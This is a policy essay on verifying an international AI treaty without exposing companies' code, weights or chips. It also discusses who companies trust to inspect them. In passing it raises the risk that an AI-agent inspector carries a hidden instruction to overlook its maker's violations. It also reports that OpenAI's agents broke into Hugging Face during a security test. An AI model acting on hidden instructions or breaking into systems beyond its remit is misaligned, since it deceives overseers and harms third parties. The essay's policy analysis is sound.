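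Checking which methods a company used is much more intrusive, because someone has to read the code. A supervised reading room with no internet connection would stop inspectors from copying files, but they would still remember what they read. Baker and colleagues mention the drastic option of physically isolating volunteer inspectors so that they can pass on only a small amount of information.

One proposal is to use AI agents as inspectors, since a company can erase an agent's memory after the inspection. In 2025 its proponents were unsure when agents would be capable enough. Capability is now probably a smaller obstacle than trust, because the companies that make the best agents are the ones that would be inspected. An agent could have a hidden instruction to overlook its maker's violations or to look more carefully at a rival's code.

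Human inspectors would be hard to recruit and harder to keep. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. An AI inspectorate with the same limit would regularly lose inspectors who had read several companies' training code, and the AI industry could pay them several times as much.

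The inspectorate could bar inspectors from joining an AI company for two years after they leave, by which time most of what they knew would be out of date. But this would make recruitment even harder, unless the inspectorate paid them during those two years.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring and use visits to follow up anomalies or make routine checks at the largest sites. Their network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, plus any readings companies volunteered. Much of this comes from utilities and customs offices, so it would reveal little of an AI company's own information. On their own, though, these data could show that a site was busy but would give little idea of what it was doing.

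### Sealed computers that both sides trust

Testing a model properly means running it, and each side has reason to distrust the other's computers. A company that hands its weights to the inspectorate may lose them, while an inspectorate that relies on the company's machines may get false results. Harack and colleagues propose a shared data centre on neutral territory, which both sides would build, inspect and guard. A check would work roughly as follows:

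1. While the company trains or runs a model, its equipment calculates a short string of characters from each file, called a cryptographic commitment, and sends it to the inspectorate. The string does not reveal the file, but no other file will match it.
2. The company later delivers the encrypted files to the neutral data centre.
3. The computers there decrypt the files and confirm that they match the strings, so the company cannot substitute a harmless model.
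4. The inspectorate's tests run on the files. The company does not see the tests in advance, because it could otherwise prepare the model to pass them.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

Baker and colleagues describe a smaller version, which they call a trusted cluster, where each side would guard against the cheating it feared most. The inspectorate would supply and run the computers. The company would control the space around them, block radio signals, search people as they left and check what the screens displayed.

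A pass-or-fail result reveals very little about a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 trillion bits, and each result contains at most one bit. An inspectorate that received 1,000 results a year would need 8 billion years to extract the whole model.

An inspectorate with secret tests could learn which of many known techniques a company used, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agreed software could restrict what a test does, for example by letting it run the model but not read individual weights. The company has to accept some risk, because a test that it could examine in full would be easier for it to cheat on.

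The company could also ask for a delay between an activity and its verification, which Harack and colleagues list as something for governments to negotiate. If inspectors checked a training run a year later, many of its methods would have lost much of their value, but a violation would also go unnoticed for a year.

The main danger is a break-in, because several companies' weights could pass through one building, making it an outstanding target for spies. Harack and colleagues write that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could currently withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that building one that could would take years of intense effort. A neutral data centre would need that level of security from its first day.

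*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a MIRI design in which devices on the network cables, known as taps, record what the company's chips send each other. Instead of sharing one computer, the company and the inspectorate each bring computers that they trust, repeat some of the work and compare the results. The forum version of the paper acknowledges that the recordings contain business secrets and customer data. The proposed safeguards include testing only random samples, keeping the equipment off the internet and wiping its memory. The system could fit existing data centres, but it is still only a proposal, and it was published partly to find out where other researchers disagree.

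Repeating the work is cheap only if the inspectorate can use the same kind of chip. If it suspects that the maker has hidden something in the chip, it may want to imitate the chip on other hardware. One expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

### Chips that sign a record of their work

Some AI chips can already keep data secret from the people who operate them. A company and an inspectorate could use this feature, called confidential computing, to run an agreed program on a specific chip, with their data encrypted so that only that program can use it. The chip would then sign the result with a digital key to prove that it ran the agreed program and nothing else. Neither side would see the other's data, such as the company's model weights or the inspectorate's test questions.

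The UK's AI Security Institute, the non-profit OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic have tried this out. According to Lawfare, they inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Lawfare points out that people can check code down to the last byte, which they can't do with a human inspector. The trial showed that the procedure works among willing partners, none of whom was trying to break the chip.

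Baker and colleagues would extend the idea to whole training runs. A chip could issue a signed certificate that a particular model came from particular code and data. Secure boot, which makes a chip start only with approved software, could stop a company from deleting or skipping certificates. Developers have already released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software.

Confidential computing seems to slow AI chips only modestly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it on Nvidia's H100 and measured a slowdown of less than 10% on typical chatbot queries, and almost none with larger models. They did not test training across thousands of chips, where encrypting the traffic between chips could slow the work more.

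The main weakness is security. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's products of this kind. Manufacturers can correct some faults with new software, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A flaw might let an AI company forge a certificate, or let an inspector read the company's weights.

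Harack and colleagues report that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it, even if the chip is sound and uses confidential computing. Readings averaged over a longer period do not carry that risk, but they still show roughly how much computation the chip is doing.

### Meters and taps outside the chips

Averaged power readings can help inspectors do the solvent factory's mass balance for AI, counting chip-hours instead of tonnes. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the company's declared work adds up to only 6 million chip-hours but the meters show every chip running at full power all month, the company has to explain the difference.

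The method misses small violations. If the meters have a margin of error of 5%, a company could hide 360,000 chip-hours, or 500 chips running all month. That would not matter much if dangerous models needed tens of thousands of chips, but the number needed falls as methods improve.

Network taps give more detail but also leak more. They work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the company shares the key, and either would make the traffic easier for a hacker to read. The devices could also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design, take apart a random sample of the devices and limit how much data each one can send.

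Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install such equipment in as little as several months of concentrated work, compared with several years for new features inside chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because accurate measurement might need one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

### Proofs that reveal only whether a rule was met

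Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of these problems if they were fast enough. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. An AI company could send the inspectorate a cryptographic commitment to its weights, run an agreed test, and attach a proof that the committed model achieved the reported score. The inspectorate would check the proof with a short calculation on its own computer. It would learn the score and perhaps the model's general design, but not the weights.

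The company has to do far more work than the inspectorate. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, which the model itself could complete in seconds. Training is harder to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 minutes for each training step of a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, for a model about 100,000 times smaller than one with a trillion weights. Faster methods may follow, but proofs of short tests will probably be practical long before proofs of whole training runs.

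A proof covers only the model that the company has committed to. It cannot rule out other models on undeclared chips, so inspectors would still need to count chips and visit sites.

| Method | What inspectors receive | What could still leak | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Numbers, types and signs of tampering | Layout of the site | Possible now |
| Reading code on site | Whatever they read | Methods, through memory | Possible now, but hard to staff |
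| Neutral data centre | Test results | Everything, if someone breaks in | A few years of work |
| Signing chips | Signed results | Everything, if the chip has a serious flaw | On some chips now, with weak security |
| Power meters | Total chip activity | Size and timing of projects, or data if readings are too frequent | Months to years, with up to millions of devices |
| Network taps | Samples of traffic or test results | Business secrets and customer data | Design stage |
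| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether the model met the rule | Very little | Works on small models, but slow |

### What already gets out

AI companies do not fully control their secrets now, so the risks of inspections should be compared with the risks the companies already face. The weakness Harack and colleagues describe in civilian data centres already exposes the companies' own copies of their model weights. Thieves have also reportedly taken much of the technology behind leading AI chips, which Baker and colleagues suggest may reduce the harm of disclosing chip designs for verification.

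Training methods stay secret only if the people who know them keep quiet, and many people inside AI companies already know something about them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though each probably knew only part of the work. Ten inspectors reading Gemini's training code would add less than 1% to Gemini's total. Each inspector would be a greater risk than an employee, because inspectors might read several companies' code and a company could not choose, dismiss or easily sue them. But for methods that hundreds of people already know, the added risk would still be fairly small.

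Companies can keep a model's weights on a few guarded systems. Giving an inspectorate a copy would create another place to steal them from, possibly with weaker security than the company's own. A company could therefore reasonably let inspectors read some of its code on site but refuse to hand over the finished model, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow the technical body to request.

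## Would AI companies rather trust an international body or their own government?

However well technology hides an AI company's data, some people will still see part of it, and the company will care whether they work for its own government or an international inspectorate. Companies' public statements lean slightly towards their own government, but their conduct suggests that they would prefer to either one private evaluators who work under contract on the company's premises.

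### What companies have said

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closest to a direct answer. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. They promised to be open about how they manage serious risks, except where this would reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They would still share those details with "trusted actors", such as their home governments or a body those governments appoint. The appointed body could be an international one. But the British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and negotiated the text, so it was always likely to favour governments.

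OpenAI has suggested both international inspections and voluntary sharing with the US government. In May 2023 its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. They did not explain how that body would protect what its inspectors learned. In March 2025 OpenAI told a White House consultation that companies could voluntarily give the federal government access to their models and knowledge in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Neither proposal shows whom OpenAI would trust with its training code, because the first concerned systems that did not exist yet and the second was lobbying against state laws.

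Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) reports that the testers OpenAI allowed to examine its o3 model before release included the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It does not show which of these OpenAI would choose if it could have only one.

### Testing by the American and British governments

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has tested leading companies' models on the same voluntary basis. Officials can do this kind of testing by running a model, without reading the training code or taking a copy of the weights.

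The American terms changed in 2026. In June the administration issued an executive order on advanced AI. In August it finished a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

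The administration had already begun to decide who could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Companies had previously decided this themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. On 11 October the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the decision, so the companies could again share models with Britain before release.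 *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried the story with no comment from the White House or the companies.

The companies had voluntarily let the British government test their models for years before Washington interrupted the testing. This suggests that American developers do not object to foreign testers as such. But Britain is a close ally, and the companies could stop whenever they liked. An inspectorate with Chinese staff and a legal right of entry would be much harder for them to accept.

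### Evaluators who work under contract

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems do what the designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

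Anthropic and OpenAI then admitted evaluators of their own choosing. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not make everything public because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It would instead show such material to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Inspectors under an AI treaty would ask for the same kinds of data.

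OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares three of these arrangements. Their terms come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the Apollo statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

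| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Set areas of training, testing and internal use |
| What the company can remove from a report | Material in categories fixed in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Confidential information, on request, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
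| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |

Anthropic loosened its terms for outside reviews of its risk reports within a few months. For an earlier review, the company could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For a second review, it could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers if it had done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore allowed the publication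 of a finding it would probably have preferred to keep private.

Critics think OpenAI has kept too much control. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

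These contracts give companies protections that the ink-solvent factory lacks at the OPCW. OpenAI approves each Transluce evaluator, supplies the computers, and sees the report before outsiders do. It is also a party to the agreement, so it can sue if somebody breaks it. Under one contract excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for ordinary information but protects a trade secret "for as long as it is a trade secret". OPCW inspectors' secrecy agreements expire five years after they leave, even for trade secrets.

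A voluntary programme mainly shows what companies will accept when they can write the terms. It is weaker evidence of whether they would rather trust an international body or their own government if both could demand entry. A middle course is possible, because Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

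### Reasons to fear one's own government

A government can hurt a company without leaking anything. It writes the rules, buys the products, brings lawsuits and can demand documents.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a large customer can do to a supplier. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could expose American systems to sabotage or spying. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law.

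According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The dispute was not about confidential data, but a company reading the judgment might hesitate to give officials a detailed account of how it controls its models, because that account could support a designation.

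Other companies may also conclude from California's lawsuit against OpenAI that candid records can end up as evidence against them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. Much of what the public knows about the break-in comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and METR's investigation. However, an incident this large would probably have led to a lawsuit anyway.

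In October 2023, President Biden also issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require AI companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, safety test results, and the location and size of large computing clusters. These reports were similar to the declarations that a treaty might require. The Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

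A new AI law could widen this exception. If Congress copied the rule that lets agencies use chemical weapons declarations to enforce other laws, compute data that a company reported under a treaty might reach antitrust lawyers.

However, a company can sue its own government. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the US government, and an OPCW-style inspectorate could have ignored both lawsuits.

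### Reasons to fear an international body

An international inspectorate would have fewer ways than a company's own government to hurt the company on purpose. The OPCW, for example, does not buy solvents, fine manufacturers or prosecute anyone, and it has no national industry to favour. The danger comes from its staff and the governments that receive its files.

Staff from rival countries would be harder to avoid at an AI inspectorate than at the OPCW. Dozens of countries have chemical industries, so Britain can turn down one inspector and still receive a competent team from elsewhere. The most advanced AI companies are nearly all American or Chinese, and each country would probably insist on having its own experts in the other's data centres. If the United States refused every Chinese inspector, China would have little reason to stay in the treaty.

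The OPCW shares companies' declarations with other governments, as MIRI's inspectorate would, and governments have been responsible for most of the known leaks. Member states are therefore probably a bigger threat to an AI company than the inspectors are, unless the new body shared as little as the IAEA does.

If confidential information leaked, the company would face the same immunity and exemption from liability that leave the solvent factory with no legal claim against the OPCW.

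An AI treaty that followed the Chemical Weapons Convention would send data through the company's own government, exposing developers to both sets of risks. A company would therefore be choosing between its government alone holding the data and both its government and the international inspectorate holding it. It might still want the inspectorate involved if that led its government to demand less, or if rivals abroad had to accept the same checks.

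### American, Chinese and European companies

American developers would probably choose their own government over an international body, even after the Pentagon dispute. They have the strongest courts to protect them from that government, and they have the most to lose from foreign inspectors because they hold many of the most valuable models. They may also have no real choice, since a government that asked companies to keep a model from British testers would be unlikely to let them send training code to an inspectorate with Chinese staff.

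Chinese companies have less room to refuse their own government. Developers of public chatbots already have to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese company could hardly say in public that it would rather trust an international body, so its silence is weak evidence of what it prefers. The secrets at stake also differ, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. They still have training methods, data and chips to protect.

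Chips may be the most sensitive of these. American export controls bar sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers have brought some in. If a Chinese company listed smuggled chips in MIRI's proposed register, that evidence could help Washington close the supply route and punish the sellers. The company would presumably want its own government to hold the register, or want an amnesty before listing the chips.

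European companies already deal with an international body that can demand their secrets. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has staff from 27 countries. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask developers of general-purpose models for documents, test the models itself, and fine companies that break the rules. Its officials must protect trade secrets and source code.

Under the EU treaties, companies can sue the EU for damage its institutions cause. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's highest court held the Commission partly liable after it gave the drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche documents that let the company identify an informant. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the court ruled that the Commission must give a company the chance to go to court before it shows that company's business secrets to a complainant. A company under inspection would benefit greatly from the *AKZO* rule,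 and an AI treaty could copy it.

A European developer might therefore accept an international inspectorate more readily than an American developer would, if the inspectorate worked like the EU. The European developer would have a particular reason to dislike the MIRI model, because American and Chinese officials would read its code while European officials might not read American or Chinese developers' code.

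### How chemical and drug makers chose

Two earlier industries had to decide whether to support international inspections. The chemical industry did. In the 1980s Western companies had supplied ingredients for Iraq's chemical weapons, and the American company Alcolac International pleaded guilty to breaking export law in its sales of thiodiglycol, the ink solvent. Manufacturers wanted to repair their reputation, and they were involved early in work on the treaty. Industry experts advised the negotiators, companies opened plants for trial inspections, and in 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra where governments and manufacturers from more than 60 countries discussed the treaty.

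The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American producers, lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The treaty would ban trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it from 2000, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The industry had also won protections in the text, including rules on confidentiality and lighter inspections for less dangerous chemicals.

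American drug makers took the opposite view of a similar plan. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the industry's trade association, opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a violation.

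Part of the reason was that many medicines come from specially bred microbes or cells, and a few of these on a swab can grow into a complete copy of the company's production stock. Companies also feared that a mistaken accusation would frighten patients away from their products.

The negotiators made concessions in the final draft of the protocol, which barred inspectors from taking samples on routine visits and let the host decide what they saw. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, still rejected it on 25 July 2001, saying it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Industry's objections were only part of the reason, because the United States also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and wanted to protect its own biodefence work. European drug makers had been more willing to accept a protocol.

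The drug makers did let the Food and Drug Administration inspect their plants and see their manufacturing methods, because they could not sell medicines without its approval. The protocol offered them no comparable benefit. This suggests that companies will give secrets to whoever controls access to the market, and that an international body has to offer them a similar benefit.

A thief can copy stolen model weights as easily as grow a stolen microbe, so on that count AI companies will probably behave like the drug makers. But an AI treaty could offer a benefit like the one that won over the chemical industry. If its members agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections, a developer would have a strong commercial reason to want its government to join.

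### If a training method leaked

Suppose an outsider reads an American developer's training code in 2029, remembers a method that cuts training costs by a fifth, and sells it to a foreign rival. The developer loses $300 million in business that it would have kept until competitors found the method themselves. The developer's remedies depend on who employed the outsider.

| Employer of the person who leaked | Whom the developer could sue | What existing law would probably not cover |
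|---|---|---|
| US government | The government, for a tort or an unpaid taking of property | A sale outside the official's job, which the government would say was not its act |
| International inspectorate like the OPCW | The inspector, if immunity does not apply | Any claim against the inspectorate |
| A foreign government's testing institute | That government, in its own courts | Most claims in American courts, where foreign states are usually immune |
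| Private evaluator | The evaluator and its employee, for breach of contract | Nothing in principle, but a nonprofit could not pay $300 million |

In every row of the table, the developer could also sue the rival. American trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this rule to Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had taken Motorola's secrets and promoted the resulting products at American trade shows. If an inspector copied a method at a data centre in Texas, that would probably meet the test, but learning it from a file in The Hague might not.

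The American law that makes the government pay for thefts by OPCW staff, 22 U.S.C. 6713, covers only the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the United States joined an AI treaty, Congress would have to pass a new law to give developers the same protection, and they would do well to ask for it before ratification.

The method could easily lose its value before a lawsuit against the rival ended. An early court order would help more than damages, but the developer would need good evidence within weeks.

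Leaked weights could also be hard to contain and to protect legally. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they remained easy to find. Once weights are public, they are no longer a trade secret. Copyright may not protect them in the United States either, because it covers only what humans have authored and a computer produces the weights automatically.

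### What a treaty could add

Negotiators could fix some of this by writing remedies into the treaty, such as having the inspectorate buy insurance against leaks. If each of 20 developers had a 1% chance a year of losing $300 million, the expected losses would be $60 million a year, well over half of the OPCW's total annual spending. Insurers would charge more than that, because nobody knows the true probability. They would also exclude theft by some of the most likely culprits. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states.

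A compensation fund would avoid the need to find an insurer. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, raise their money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea, and cap the payment for each spill. An AI fund could similarly collect a levy on large training runs. But developers would then be paying for damage that spies and careless governments had caused. The theft of a method is also much harder to prove than an oil spill, so a fund would attract doubtful claims. Still, few voters would want public money to go to rich AI companies, so governments might only accept a fund paid for by the industry.

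Binding arbitration open to companies would help with proof. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which already acts as registry for the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission, has had rules since 1996 for disputes between international organisations and private parties. Companies have also brought claims against states before international tribunals for decades. After the hostage crisis in Tehran, the United States and Iran set up a tribunal in The Hague where American businesses recovered more than $2 billion.

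A company hiding a violation could use arbitration to harass the inspectors. The treaty could limit this by allowing claims only for money, and only after the inspection report was complete, so that no arbitrator could stop an inspection. Making the process quick would be harder, because investors' cases against states often take several years. A company bringing a claim would also have to show the arbitrators the secret it was trying to protect. Arbitrators could at least shift the burden of proof, as the American statute does, once the company had shown that the inspectors had access to its method and that a rival had started using it soon afterwards.

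The treaty could also waive a staff member's immunity automatically once an independent panel found enough evidence of a deliberate leak, instead of leaving the decision to the head of the inspectorate. A hostile government could abuse this rule by inventing a case against an inspector who had found something. The panel would therefore need members whom the inspected country had not chosen, and any trial should take place outside that country. Even then, the inspector could not repay $300 million, so the rule would mostly be a deterrent.

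Arbitration and a fund would do more together than either would alone, since an award is worth little if the inspectorate cannot pay it. Governments would have to make concessions to provide both, and they offered neither to the chemical industry, which supported its treaty anyway. AI companies would have more bargaining power if they asked while the treaty was still being negotiated, because inspectors would need help from the companies' engineers to make the checks work.
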